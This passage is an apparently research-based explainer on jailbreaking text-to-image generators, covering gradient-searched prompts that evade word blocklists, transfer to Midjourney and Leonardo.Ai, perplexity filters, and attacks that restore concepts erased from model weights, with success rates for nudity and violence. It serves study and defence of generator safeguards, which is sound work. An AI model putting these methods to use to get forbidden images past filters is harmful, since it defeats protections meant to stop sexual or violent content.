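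## Optimising prompts with gradients, and why the results look garbled

SneakyPrompt had to try its new wordings on a service to see whether they worked. An attacker who has a copy of the generator's text encoder can skip most of those queries. The generator receives a prompt only as the embedding the encoder produces, so two prompts with nearly the same embedding should give nearly the same picture. The attacker can therefore search by comparing embeddings, without generating any pictures. For the cat-free service, the attacker looks for a string that doesn't contain the word "cat" but whose embedding is close to that of "a cat asleep on a windowsill".

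With $\tau$ for the text encoder, $p^*$ for the target prompt, $W(p)$ for the words of a candidate prompt $p$ and $B$ for the blocklist, the task is

$$\max_{p}\ \cos\big(\tau(p),\tau(p^*)\big)\qquad\text{with}\qquad W(p)\cap B=\varnothing$$

The target prompt can contain as many banned words as the attacker likes, because the attacker never submits it.

Gradients only help with small changes, and tokens don't allow those. The vocabulary has no token 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". Trying every combination is hopeless too. With CLIP's 49,152 entries, the number of eight-token prompts is

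$$49{,}152^8\approx3.4\times10^{37}$$

Researchers usually get round this either by optimising continuous vectors and projecting them onto real tokens, or by using the gradient to rank possible token swaps.

### Continuous vectors and real tokens

Each token enters the encoder as a vector, a list of numbers that a program can change smoothly. It is difficult to turn the optimised vectors back into tokens a person can type. If the program picks the nearest real tokens only at the end, the prompt loses much of its effect. Converting back after every step can leave the program stuck, because a small step often leads back to the token it started from.

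*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, a method that keeps a continuous vector for each position in the prompt. At each step, PEZ finds the real token nearest to each vector, calculates the gradient at those tokens, and uses that gradient to move the vectors.

Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, at 0 and 1 on a line, and the gradient at 0 gives a step of 0.2 towards 1. A program that rounds after every step moves to 0.2 and goes back to 0 every time. PEZ keeps the unrounded vector between steps, so it moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token is 1.

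Most of the image experiments started from a picture and searched for a prompt whose embedding matched it. On pictures from LAION's web collection, PEZ did almost as well with eight optimised tokens as a specialised tool did with about 77. The pictures that Stable Diffusion 2 generated from the prompts had a similarity to the originals of 0.697 for PEZ and 0.707 for the tool. Prompts longer than about 16 tokens matched the originals more closely in CLIP but did not produce better pictures. A search can overfit to closeness in the encoder, which is only a proxy for what the attacker wants.

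The method works just as well when the target is text, and this version gets past blocklists. At the time, Midjourney refused prompts containing "Afghan" because of a copyright problem with a famous photograph of an Afghan girl. Wen and colleagues optimised a prompt towards "Afghan girl" while excluding the banned word, and Midjourney reproduced the photograph. This is a single demonstration with no success rate, but it shows why a longer blocklist doesn't help much. If the company bans the words in the new prompt, the attacker can exclude those too and run the program again.

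### Ranking token swaps

The second approach uses real tokens throughout. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) developed it to mislead text classifiers. In one example, changing a single letter of "mood" made the classifier relabel a news item about the Soweto township from "World" to "Sci/Tech". *AutoPrompt*, a 2020 paper on language models (not the 2025 attack of the same name), used the same idea to choose whole tokens.

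Let $S$ be the score that the attacker wants to raise, $e_i$ the input embedding of the token at position $i$, and $g_i$ the gradient of $S$ with respect to $e_i$. For a small change $\delta$, the score changes by about $g_i\cdot\delta$. Replacing the token with another whose embedding is $e'$ is a change of $\delta=e'-e_i$, so

$$\Delta S\approx g_i\cdot(e'-e_i)=g_i\cdot e'-g_i\cdot e_i$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the program can rank the whole vocabulary at position $i$ by computing only $g_i\cdot e'$ for each token. One forward and one backward run of the encoder give the gradients for all positions. Testing every single-token swap in an eight-token prompt exactly would take about 393,000 runs.

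For a small example, suppose an encoder just averages two tokens, each a pair of numbers, and the score is how far the average points in the target direction $t=(1,0)$:

$$S=t\cdot\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}$$

The gradient on each token is $t/2=(0.5,0)$. The first token is (0.2, 0.8), and the program considers two replacements. For (0.9, 0.3) the gain is

$$(0.5,0)\cdot(0.7,-0.5)=0.35$$

and for (0.1, 1.0) it is

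$$(0.5,0)\cdot(-0.1,0.2)=-0.05$$

so the program prefers the first. If that token happens to be "cat", the program strikes it from the list and looks for the next best.

The estimates are exact here because the score is a weighted sum. For cosine similarity they are only approximate, because it isn't a weighted sum and swapping a token isn't a small change. If the second token is (0.4, 0.6), replacing it with (0.9, 0.3) raises the cosine similarity from 0.39 to 0.82, a gain of 0.43, whereas the rule gives 0.51. The rule still ranks the two candidates correctly. Attacks therefore use the ranking to make a shortlist, then calculate the true score of each prompt on it.

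### Why nobody would write these prompts

The objective measures only closeness in the encoder's space, so a readable sentence scores no better than a pile of fragments at the same distance. The averaging encoder above would even give the same score to any reordering of a prompt. CLIP does take account of word order, but it produces an embedding for every sequence, sensible or not. Readable sentences make up a minute share of the $3.4\times10^{37}$ possibilities, so a search that ignores readability will almost never end on one. The blocklist makes a readable result even less likely by removing the words a person would naturally use.

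Wen and colleagues found that their prompts mixed gibberish with informative words. For example, a prompt for a picture of a campfire under the night sky contained "campfire" and "milkyway". Some prompts included emojis, which convey a lot of meaning in one token.

In other cases the meaning comes from the combination of tokens. Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, found that the prompt "louisiana argonhilton deta" made Stable Diffusion draw lizards. None of the prompt's four tokens did so alone, according to the image classifier they used.

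An attacker can add a reward for natural text. Wen and colleagues did this in a separate experiment, optimising prompts to help language models classify text. The reward had a weight of only 0.003, and the prompts still weren't coherent English. A larger weight would make the prompts more readable, but they would match the target less closely.

### MMA-Diffusion

*MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2023, a different team from SneakyPrompt's) used the ranking method to attack image safeguards. Its program starts with random tokens and ranks the vocabulary at each position. It then draws a batch of prompts from the best candidates, calculates each one's actual similarity to the target, and keeps the closest match for the next round. Tokens on a list of sensitive words get a score of minus infinity, so the program never picks them.

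Banning tokens can still let a forbidden word through, because two permitted fragments can join to form it. The 2025 attack *AutoPrompt* addresses this by also checking the last complete word after each new token.

The team optimised prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 1,000 sexual captions, then ran the same prompts on three other open generators. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of four pictures was sexual, averaged over three automatic judges. For comparison, it also gives results for about 1,000 sexual prompts from I2P, which people wrote without trying to beat a safeguard.

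| Generator | MMA-Diffusion | I2P prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 83% | 61% |
| SDXL, a larger successor | 74% | 43% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Medium setting | 77% | 33% |
| An open copy of DALL·E 2 | 10% | 7% |

The rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 83% to 68% when each prompt produced one picture instead of four. The team attributes the low figures for the DALL·E 2 copy to the copy's poor pictures, so those figures are weak evidence about OpenAI's own system.

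The only text filter in these tests was a word list, the easiest kind to get past. The tests used Stable Diffusion's image checker as one of three ways to judge the results, but not to block pictures. It flagged at least one of the four pictures for 80% of the prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. A user with the checker switched on would have got a black image in place of each flagged picture.

Shared text encoders help explain why attacks transfer between the open models. Safe Latent Diffusion uses the same text encoder as ordinary Stable Diffusion. SDXL has two encoders (Han and Li, 2026, *ForceForget*), and one of them is the version of CLIP in Stable Diffusion 1.5. An attack tuned to that encoder was therefore partly tuned to SDXL as well.

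Yang and colleagues think the attack beat Safe Latent Diffusion because that method's description of unsafe content consists of fixed words, most of which their prompts avoid. This is doubtful, because the safety term compares noise predictions, not words, and the attack is designed to give its prompts the same embedding as captions that do contain the words. A simpler explanation is that the Medium setting removes only part of the unsafe content, even for ordinary prompts. But the strongest setting didn't do well either when Han and Li tested it on the 1,000 prompts released by the MMA-Diffusion team. It removed the nudity from only 30% of the pictures, while most of the concept erasure methods in the same comparison removed it from over 90%.

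### Transfer to Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai

Two commercial services were a harder test because the attackers couldn't inspect their filters or encoders. The team took 30 target prompts on six themes, including horror, politics and well-known people, and made ten adversarial prompts for each. It counted a target as a success if at least one of the ten passed the filter and produced a picture that human evaluators accepted. The attack succeeded for 83% of the targets on Midjourney and 90% on Leonardo.Ai.

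The rates for single prompts are lower and depend heavily on the theme. Across all 300 prompts, the published figures work out to about 32% for Midjourney and 72% for Leonardo.Ai. On Midjourney, 22% of the 50 sexual prompts passed the filter, and 18% of those produced a sexual picture. That is about two prompts, so the attack worked for at most two of the five sexual targets. Leonardo.Ai let through 64% of the same 50 prompts, and 38% succeeded. These tests are years old, and both services may have changed their filters since.

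Every prompt for a well-known person got past Midjourney's filter, but fewer than half produced the right person. The program had excluded the names from the prompts, and those meant to produce Joe Biden often produced Barack Obama instead. The encoder presumably represents the two men similarly, and the objective distinguishes them only by those representations.

The team also attacked the image checker separately, by making invisible changes to photographs that users submit for editing. These changes got 89% of the test images past Stable Diffusion's checker, but only 20% to 31% past two other checkers.

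### Pushing a prompt away from its meaning

The same encoder had already been the target of an attack with the opposite aim. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, added five characters to a harmless prompt and chose them to make the embedding as different as possible from the original:

$$\min_{p'}\ \cos\big(\tau(p),\tau(p')\big)$$

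Adding certain characters to a prompt can spoil the picture, but this isn't a jailbreak because it doesn't produce a forbidden one. In a test on 20 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average similarity between prompt and picture was 0.277 without extra characters and 0.271 with five random ones. Choosing the characters with a gradient method lowered it to 0.226, and a genetic algorithm, which mutates a population of strings and keeps the best, lowered it to 0.203.

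In one case, adding five characters after "A black bicycle against a brick wall" made the generator draw robots. The string began with "E", so the team wondered whether the robots came from "wall E" matching the name of the film robot WALL-E. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding just the "E" left the score almost unchanged, at 0.297 compared with 0.293 for the original prompt, while the full string lowered it to 0.217.

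A second version of the attack removed one thing from the image and tried to keep the rest. To find which numbers in the embedding represented "a young man", Zhuang and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten sentences ending in "and a young man", then compared the embeddings with and without that ending. They kept only the numbers that changed in the same direction all ten times, and searched for five characters that would disrupt those numbers.

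MMA-Diffusion reverses the goal, pulling the embedding towards a target instead of pushing it away. When its team gave Zhuang and colleagues' three search methods the new goal, the methods succeeded for 25% to 37% of prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 83% for MMA-Diffusion. The comparison favours MMA-Diffusion because it could choose every token, while the older methods had to keep the target prompt, with its sensitive words masked, and could only add to it. Of the older methods, the one using gradients did worst. In Zhuang and colleagues' own test, it had beaten a greedy search but lost to a genetic algorithm. Gradients therefore aren't essential for finding a short addition, since the encoder runs quickly enough to test many strings directly.

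### Searching with neither gradients nor an encoder

Maus and colleagues assumed that the attacker can't see inside the system. Their program also proposes continuous vectors and projects them onto permitted tokens, but it then has to generate pictures and use an image classifier to estimate how likely they are to show the chosen subject. An optimiser uses these estimates to propose better vectors. It searches a space of 3,072 dimensions (four tokens of 768 numbers each), and the team allowed up to 5,000 prompts per subject.

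Their rule against obvious words was stricter than most blocklists. For each subject, they tried each of the roughly 50,000 tokens on its own and excluded any that gave the subject a probability above about 5%. In the cat example, this would rule out "kitten", cat emojis, and any unrelated-looking fragment that happens to produce cats.

With the rule in place, the better of two optimisers still found prompts for 7 of 12 narrow subjects and 12 of 20 broad ones. A prompt counted as a success if the classifier ranked the chosen subject first for most of five pictures. These rates overstate how well the search generally works, because the team had picked subjects for which it had already succeeded without the rule. In the earlier test without the rule, the search succeeded for only 18.5% of 400 narrow subjects.

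### Detecting garbled text with perplexity

A string like "louisiana argonhilton deta" is unlikely English, and a language model can measure how unlikely. Such a model reads a text from left to right and gives each token $x_i$ a probability based on those before it. The perplexity of a text with $n$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

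Suppose the model gives the four tokens of a prompt probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a fragment with a probability of 1 in 262,144 replaces the last token, the perplexity rises to 64. A perplexity check refuses any prompt whose perplexity is above some threshold.

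*AutoPrompt* (2025) used the language model Qwen2.5-7B to measure the perplexity of prompts from several attacks. Prompts from Ring-A-Bell, the attack that reworded I2P prompts to get past Safe Latent Diffusion, averaged 11,646. Two gradient-based attacks, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, averaged 4,599 and 2,776. *AutoPrompt*'s own prompts, which a language model writes, averaged 167.

Perplexity varied widely among the UnlearnDiffAtk prompts. The published variance gives a standard deviation of about 11,700, four times the mean. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so a few extreme prompts must account for much of that mean, and many others must have scored far lower. A threshold that catches the average prompt could therefore miss many of them. The comparison also left out MMA-Diffusion.

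Short additions are harder to detect because perplexity averages over the whole text. In a 40-token prompt where the other 39 tokens each have a probability of 1/4, the rare fragment from the example raises the perplexity only from 4 to 5.3. A perplexity check therefore suits prompts garbled from start to finish, like MMA-Diffusion's, but could easily miss one "mowwly" in an otherwise normal sentence. The service could score every short stretch of the prompt separately, but then each harmless prompt would have many more chances to be flagged by mistake.

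Innocent prompts are often strange too, because people type strings of keywords, artists' names and camera settings, make spelling mistakes, and write in languages that the scoring model may handle poorly. A company would have to set the threshold using real prompts from its own users rather than ordinary prose. Trained text filters can also learn to recognise garbled prompts.

Attackers can respond by penalising high perplexity in the objective, as *AutoPrompt* does. Removing this penalty raised the average perplexity of its prompts only from 167 to 198, so they are probably readable mainly because a language model writes them.

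### Generators that read prompts with a language model

All the gradient attacks on image generators described above relied on CLIP. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX also encode the prompt with T5, a language model trained on text alone. The ranking rule would still work with T5, since it needs only gradients and a list of token embeddings. *AutoPrompt* (2020) used it on language models before anyone applied it to image generators.

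The objective is harder to carry over from CLIP to T5. CLIP was trained to summarise a text in one embedding, so that cosine similarity reflects what a picture of the text would look like. T5 had no such training and produces a separate vector for each token. Matching all these vectors in order could force the attacker back towards the original wording, which the blocklist forbids. The attacker could instead score prompts by their effect on the generator, but each step of the search would then need far more computation.

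Prompts developed on CLIP may also lose their effect with T5, which has a different vocabulary and so splits the same text into different tokens. In a generator that uses both encoders, CLIP would receive something close to the target, while T5 might receive noise. How much of the forbidden subject appears in the image would depend on how heavily the generator relies on each encoder.

There is some evidence that prompts optimised on one language model can work on others. Wen and colleagues optimised prompts on GPT-2 Large to help it tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then tried them on four larger models. With the fluency reward, accuracy rose from 53% to 63% on a version of T5 and from 59% to 72% on the largest model, OPT-6.7B. Prompts optimised without the reward did almost as well. But sorting film reviews is a much less exacting task than reproducing a particular picture.

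*AutoPrompt* (2025) states that the older attacks it was compared with had not been adapted to SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX. The paper tested only its own attack on these models, and published sample pictures without success rates. That attack produced readable prompts and didn't use the generator's gradients, so the samples don't show whether garbled prompts would still work on a generator that encodes prompts with T5.

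## Erasing concepts from the generator, and prompts that bring them back

Anyone who runs an open model can leave out its image checker or the safety term of Safe Latent Diffusion, so some developers build the safeguard into the weights, where it is harder to remove. The most direct way is to retrain the generator without the unwanted pictures, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that this took 150,000 GPU-hours. On the I2P prompts, version 2.0 still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

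Gandikota and colleagues proposed removing one concept from a finished model with a short round of extra training (fine-tuning). Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept and no pictures. MacPrompt's cat prompts later got past ESD, although its developers had written that nobody could circumvent it, even with access to the weights.

### How ESD erases a concept

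ESD aims to make a picture $x$ less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

$$P_{\theta'}(x)\propto\frac{P_\theta(x)}{P_\theta(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\theta'$ for the new ones, and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model gives one picture a 90% chance of being a cat and another a 1% chance. With $\eta=1$, the second picture becomes 90 times more likely relative to the first than before.

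A diffusion model doesn't calculate these probabilities directly, so the team translated the aim into noise predictions:

$$\epsilon_{\theta'}(z,c)\leftarrow\epsilon_\theta(z,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z,\varnothing)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is how much the word "cat" changes the noise prediction. Ordinary guidance adds this term, but here it is subtracted. If the original model predicts 0.10 for an empty prompt and 0.40 for "cat", the new model learns to predict $0.10-0.30=-0.20$ for "cat". At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original's noise estimate would be $0.10+7.5\times0.30=2.35$. The erased model's would be $0.10+7.5\times(-0.20-0.10)=-2.15$, so asking for a cat now pushes the picture away from one.

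Training uses two copies of the generator, one that is trained and a frozen copy of the original. The first produces half-finished pictures from the prompt "cat". The frozen copy makes both predictions for each picture, and 1,000 small updates move the first copy towards the target in the formula. Safe Latent Diffusion does a similar subtraction every time someone makes a picture, whereas ESD trains the network to do it, so it needs no extra code.

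Training only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the picture, removes Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him and leaves other styles mostly unchanged. Training the other layers removes his style more widely but also damages other artists' styles. The team recommended the wider version for nudity, which many I2P prompts produce without mentioning it.

That version reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Stronger erasure removed more, but it also made ordinary objects harder for a classifier to recognise.

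| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Whole objects were harder to erase cleanly. The team made ten models, each trained to erase one kind of object. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%. Accuracy on the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. The classifier still recognised churches in 54.2% of pictures from the model meant to erase them, because the training sometimes removed the crosses and left the buildings.

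Other methods skip the training run. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) calls them closed-form methods, because they calculate the new weights directly instead of approaching them in many small steps. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), for example, changes only the cross-attention weights, so that "cat" has the effect of some other text while the concepts on a list to be preserved change as little as possible.

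### Attacking with the original model as a guide

Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting4Debugging*, assume an attacker who has the weights of both the defended model and the original. The original draws the forbidden picture from an ordinary prompt $P$, and the program adds noise to it. It then searches for a prompt $P^*$ that makes the defended model predict the same noise as the original:

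$$\min_{P^*}\ \big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,P)-\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,P^*)\big\|^2$$

Two models that make the same predictions from the same starting point should produce similar pictures. The program chooses its tokens the same way PEZ does. Anyone with the original model could generate the picture directly, so the method makes more sense as a test for developers, which is how the team presents it.

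The team tested it on I2P's nudity prompts. For each defended model, they generated three pictures per prompt and kept only the prompts that produced nudity on an undefended model but not on the defended one. This left 361 prompts for ESD, 112 for Safe Latent Diffusion's Strong setting and 204 for its Max setting. One version of the attack writes 16 new tokens from scratch, and another inserts a new token after every three tokens of the original prompt. An attack counted as successful if a nudity detector flagged at least one of three pictures.

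| Defended model | Random tokens inserted | 16 new tokens | Chosen tokens inserted | Either version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% | 51% | 47% | 67% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Strong | 23% | 34% | 38% | 55% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 23% | 26% | 39% | 53% |

Random tokens brought nudity back for a fair share of the prompts. Against Safe Latent Diffusion's Max setting, shuffling the words of the original prompt worked 28% of the time, slightly better than adding 16 tokens chosen by the search. The search therefore helped much more against ESD than against Safe Latent Diffusion.

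However, Chin and colleagues found that the safety guidance mainly hindered the search. When they switched it off while looking for the 16 tokens and on again for the test, the success rate rose from 26% to 41% against Max and from 34% to 50% against Strong. An attacker who leaves the guidance on during the search will therefore overestimate how well the guidance works.

The prompts also transferred between defences, but unevenly. Of the prompts found on ESD, 95% also worked against Max, but only 18% of those found on Max worked against ESD. In early 2024, prompts that had worked against all four defended models in the study succeeded 31% of the time on Midjourney and 9% on DALL·E 3.

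### Attacking with only a text encoder

Ring-A-Bell, the attack by Hsu and colleagues that reworded I2P prompts, needs neither the original model nor the defended one. It starts with pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, such as "a cat on a chair" and "a chair". With $f$ for the text encoder, the average difference between their embeddings gives a direction for the concept:

$$\hat c=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(P_i^{\text{with}})-f(P_i^{\text{without}})\big]$$

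Averaging the differences between paired embeddings removes much of what is specific to one sentence, such as the chair. Suppose one pair has the embeddings (0.9, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.5), and another has (0.7, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.6). The differences are (0.6, −0.1) and (0.4, 0.3), and their average, (0.5, 0.1), is the direction. The program adds a multiple of this direction to the embedding of a starting prompt. If "a sunny windowsill" has the embedding (0.2, 0.8), adding three times the direction gives (1.7, 1.1). A genetic algorithm then searches for tokens whose embedding is close to that point.

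The team used 50 pairs for nudity and 30 for violence, and rewrote 95 I2P prompts for nudity and 250 for violence. Each prompt produced one picture. In the "three versions" columns, a prompt counts as a success if any of its three differently tuned rewrites worked.

| Model | Nudity, original prompts | Nudity, one version | Nudity, three versions | Violence, original prompts | Violence, one version | Violence, three versions |
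|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, undefended | 53% | 94% | 98% | 60% | 96% | over 99% |
| ESD | 13% | 36% | 56% | 42% | 54% | 86% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Medium | 31% | 92% | 100% | 34% | 76% | 97% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Strong | 13% | 61% | 86% | 21% | 50% | 80% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 2% | 42% | 58% | 16% | 19% | 40% |

The rate also rose sharply on the undefended model. Many I2P prompts refer to nudity only vaguely, and adding the concept makes the request stronger. Part of the increase on the defended models must come from this effect rather than from getting past the defense.

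The violence results also depend on the Q16 classifier used as the judge. The rate against ESD was 66% with 20 text pairs all about blood. It fell to 54% when the team added pairs about firearms and robbery, probably because Q16 recognises blood more easily.

The search method also made a large difference. Against ESD, replacing the genetic algorithm with PEZ reduced the nudity rate from 36% to 12%, about the same as for the original prompts. Adding Stable Diffusion's image checker after ESD reduced the nudity rate from 36% to 9%, but the violence rate only from 54% to 49%.

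### Using the erased model as a classifier

An attacker who has only an erased model and a picture of the forbidden subject can use UnlearnDiffAtk, introduced by Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*. It relies on the fact that a diffusion model can label pictures as well as make them. The attacker adds known noise $\epsilon$ to a picture and has the model predict it under several prompts. The prompt that describes the picture best should give the smallest error. With $L_i$ for the average squared error under prompt $c_i$, and all prompts equally likely beforehand, the probabilities are

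$$P(c_i\mid x)=\frac{e^{-L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

If the error is 0.8 for "cat" and 1.1 for "fox", the model gives the picture a 57% chance of being a cat.

The attack takes a picture of a cat and looks for the prompt $c'$ that the erased model would give it as a label. Since the errors for other prompts don't depend on $c'$, the team simplified the task to making its own error small:

$$\min_{c'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,c')\big\|^2$$

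The program puts three to five new tokens in front of the original prompt. It needs gradients from the erased model, but it saves computation by not using an unerased copy or a separate image classifier. The picture can come from the internet.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk on models from which they had erased ten objects and three art styles, one at a time. A classifier recognised the erased concept in 27% of the pictures from models edited with UCE. For ESD, the rate was 21% when the erasure had changed only the cross-attention layers and 17% when it had changed the other layers. With ordinary prompts, all three rates were below 5%.

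### The word is gone but the cat remains

All three attacks work by finding other text that produces the same picture. This suggests that erasure often breaks the link between the word "cat" and pictures of cats while leaving the model able to draw them. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) tested this on seven methods, including ESD, UCE and Safe Latent Diffusion.

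The attacker had the defended model's weights and some example pictures, but could not change the weights. For most of the methods, the program minimised the same kind of error as UnlearnDiffAtk, but searched over arbitrary lists of numbers rather than just the embeddings of real tokens. The resulting list works like a new word for the concept. Nobody could type it into a website, though someone running the model on their own computer can feed it in directly.

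The test used ten kinds of object. When the prompts named the object, a classifier recognised it in 9.9% of pictures on average across the seven erasure methods. When the prompts used the learned word instead, the average rose to 57.9%, compared with 77.9% for the original Stable Diffusion. The rate rose from 0.2% to 60.1% for ESD and from 2.9% to 59.4% for UCE. For two celebrities, the average rose from 8% to 67%.

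Safe Latent Diffusion's Medium setting went from 23.0% to 79.5%, but only after the team adapted the search to account for the guidance. The Max setting was the hardest of all to get past, but it could also completely change a picture's content, which makes it less useful for ordinary requests.

The learned word might have taught the model about the object instead of bringing back what it had already learned. To check, Pham and colleagues trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the second model's training. The method worked much worse for the missing digit. Words learned on erased models also worked in the original Stable Diffusion, so the erased models still used much the same internal representation. The team concluded that the seven methods behave like filters on the input.

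Their own figures contain exceptions. A method called Forget-Me-Not reduced churches and English springer spaniels to 0%, and the learned words didn't bring either back. But after the same method erased parachutes, the learned words brought them back to 93%. How deeply a method erases a concept therefore seems to depend on the concept as well.

### Deeper erasure and what it costs

Lu and colleagues tested methods that try to remove a model's ability to draw a concept. One is gradient ascent, which runs the usual training in reverse so that the model gets worse at predicting noise in pictures of the concept. Another, called a task vector, trains the model to draw the concept more often, measures how the weights changed, and moves them the opposite way.

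They also tested two methods that account for attacks. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts that bring the concept back, then fine-tunes the model to erase it more robustly. RECE, a closed-form method, repeatedly finds embeddings that still produce the concept and erases those too. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the intended subject. A good method has low figures in every column except the last.

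| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned word | UnlearnDiffAtk | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention layers | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD, other layers | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

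The methods differ little in the first column, the test a developer would naturally run first, but they differ clearly on the learned word. STEREO, task vectors and gradient ascent mostly resist it, though their pictures of unrelated things are recognisable only 52% to 60% of the time, compared with at least 70% for the others. If the cat-free service used one of these three methods, a user who asked for a church or a golf ball would more often get something else.

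RECE did well against UnlearnDiffAtk with little damage to other pictures, but the learned word defeated it more often than not. Typed tokens are a small part of the space that the learned word can use, so a defence can block typed attacks and still miss much of that space. Resistance to UnlearnDiffAtk matters more for a hosted service, where users can only type, but the learned word is a realistic threat to a published model.

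Even STEREO did not remove the concept completely. When the team had the original model do the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model do the rest, a classifier recognised the concept in 21% of pictures for STEREO, 62% for UCE and 3% for gradient ascent. When the original model did only the first five steps, STEREO's rate fell to 3%, so its erasure seems to work largely by preventing the concept from forming early in denoising.

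A simpler test used no adversarial prompt, but added extra noise after each denoising step and kept the best of several pictures. This brought the concept back in 31% of pictures from the cross-attention version of ESD, a higher rate than with UnlearnDiffAtk. A low success rate for one prompt attack is therefore weak evidence that a concept has been erased.

The same trade-off appears in generators that build pictures piece by piece. *Obliviate* (2026) erases concepts from three of these, with a strength setting much like ESD's $\eta$. In EMU3-GEN, stronger erasure removed more of the concept but made the FID, the measure of picture quality, much worse. In Liquid, moderate strengths removed much of the concept while keeping the FID close to the original model's.

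### ForceForget

In June 2026, Han and Li published ForceForget, which tries to avoid this trade-off by rewarding good pictures as well as safe ones. The generator draws pictures from a few sexual prompts, and an image classifier scores how safe each picture is. Another program writes a caption for each picture and deletes the sexual words, leaving, for example, "a woman with blond hair". A second score measures how well the picture matches the cleaned caption and the phrase "a photo of person wearing cloth". Reinforcement learning then adjusts small sets of added weights to increase the total score.

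On the full I2P set, a detector found 38 exposed body parts in ForceForget's pictures, compared with 133 for ESD and 810 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. ForceForget still produced recognisable celebrities in 90.7% of attempts, although its training pushed pictures of people in one direction. Picture quality suffered, with FID rising from 19.59 to 26.73, worse than ESD's 23.63 and RECE's 22.12.

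In tests with adversarial prompts, it produced no nudity from 285 Ring-A-Bell prompts or 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts, and it failed on only one of 272 Prompting4Debugging prompts, a success rate of 99.63%. ESD's success rates were 64% on Ring-A-Bell, 96% on MMA-Diffusion and 83% on Prompting4Debugging.

But the three attack teams had already released these prompts, which they developed without ForceForget. Some may have been weak to begin with, since 37% of the Prompting4Debugging prompts produced no nudity on the undefended model either. The test doesn't measure how well an attacker would do by running the search again on ForceForget's own weights. That would be easy to try, because Prompting4Debugging and UnlearnDiffAtk both target models of this kind.

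Han and Li also applied the method to SDXL. The method would need further changes to work on FLUX, because ForceForget's added layer assumes the one-way cross-attention of Stable Diffusion, while in FLUX text and image influence each other in both directions.

### Retraining the erased model

Concept Score Relearning, which Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, presented in September 2026, changes the weights again instead of looking for a prompt. It works on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev. The training target for the erased model is

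$$f_{\theta'}(z,c)\leftarrow f_\theta(z,\varnothing)+\eta\,\big[f_\theta(z,c)-f_\theta(z,\varnothing)\big]$$

where $f$ is whatever the model normally predicts, noise for Stable Diffusion and a direction of change for FLUX. This is ESD's formula with a plus sign. In the earlier example, with $\eta=3$, the target for "cat" is $0.10+3\times0.30=1.00$, which pulls towards a cat even harder than the original's 0.40 did.

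The team attacked six erasure methods on each generator. Under a strict definition of nudity, the average success rate rose from 7.6% to 50.5% on FLUX.1-dev and from 8.6% to 40.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For violence, it rose from 21% to 71% on FLUX and from 39% to 60% on Stable Diffusion. The retraining took about five minutes on FLUX and less than three on Stable Diffusion, using one graphics card. The six methods did not include ForceForget or STEREO, so their resistance to this attack is unknown.

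For comparison, the team ran the older prompt attacks on the same models. On FLUX.1-dev, averaged across the six methods, Ring-A-Bell reached about 20%, UnlearnDiffAtk 16% and Prompting4Debugging 13%. Prompt attacks can therefore have some effect on a generator with a T5 encoder, though these versions had to be adapted to it.

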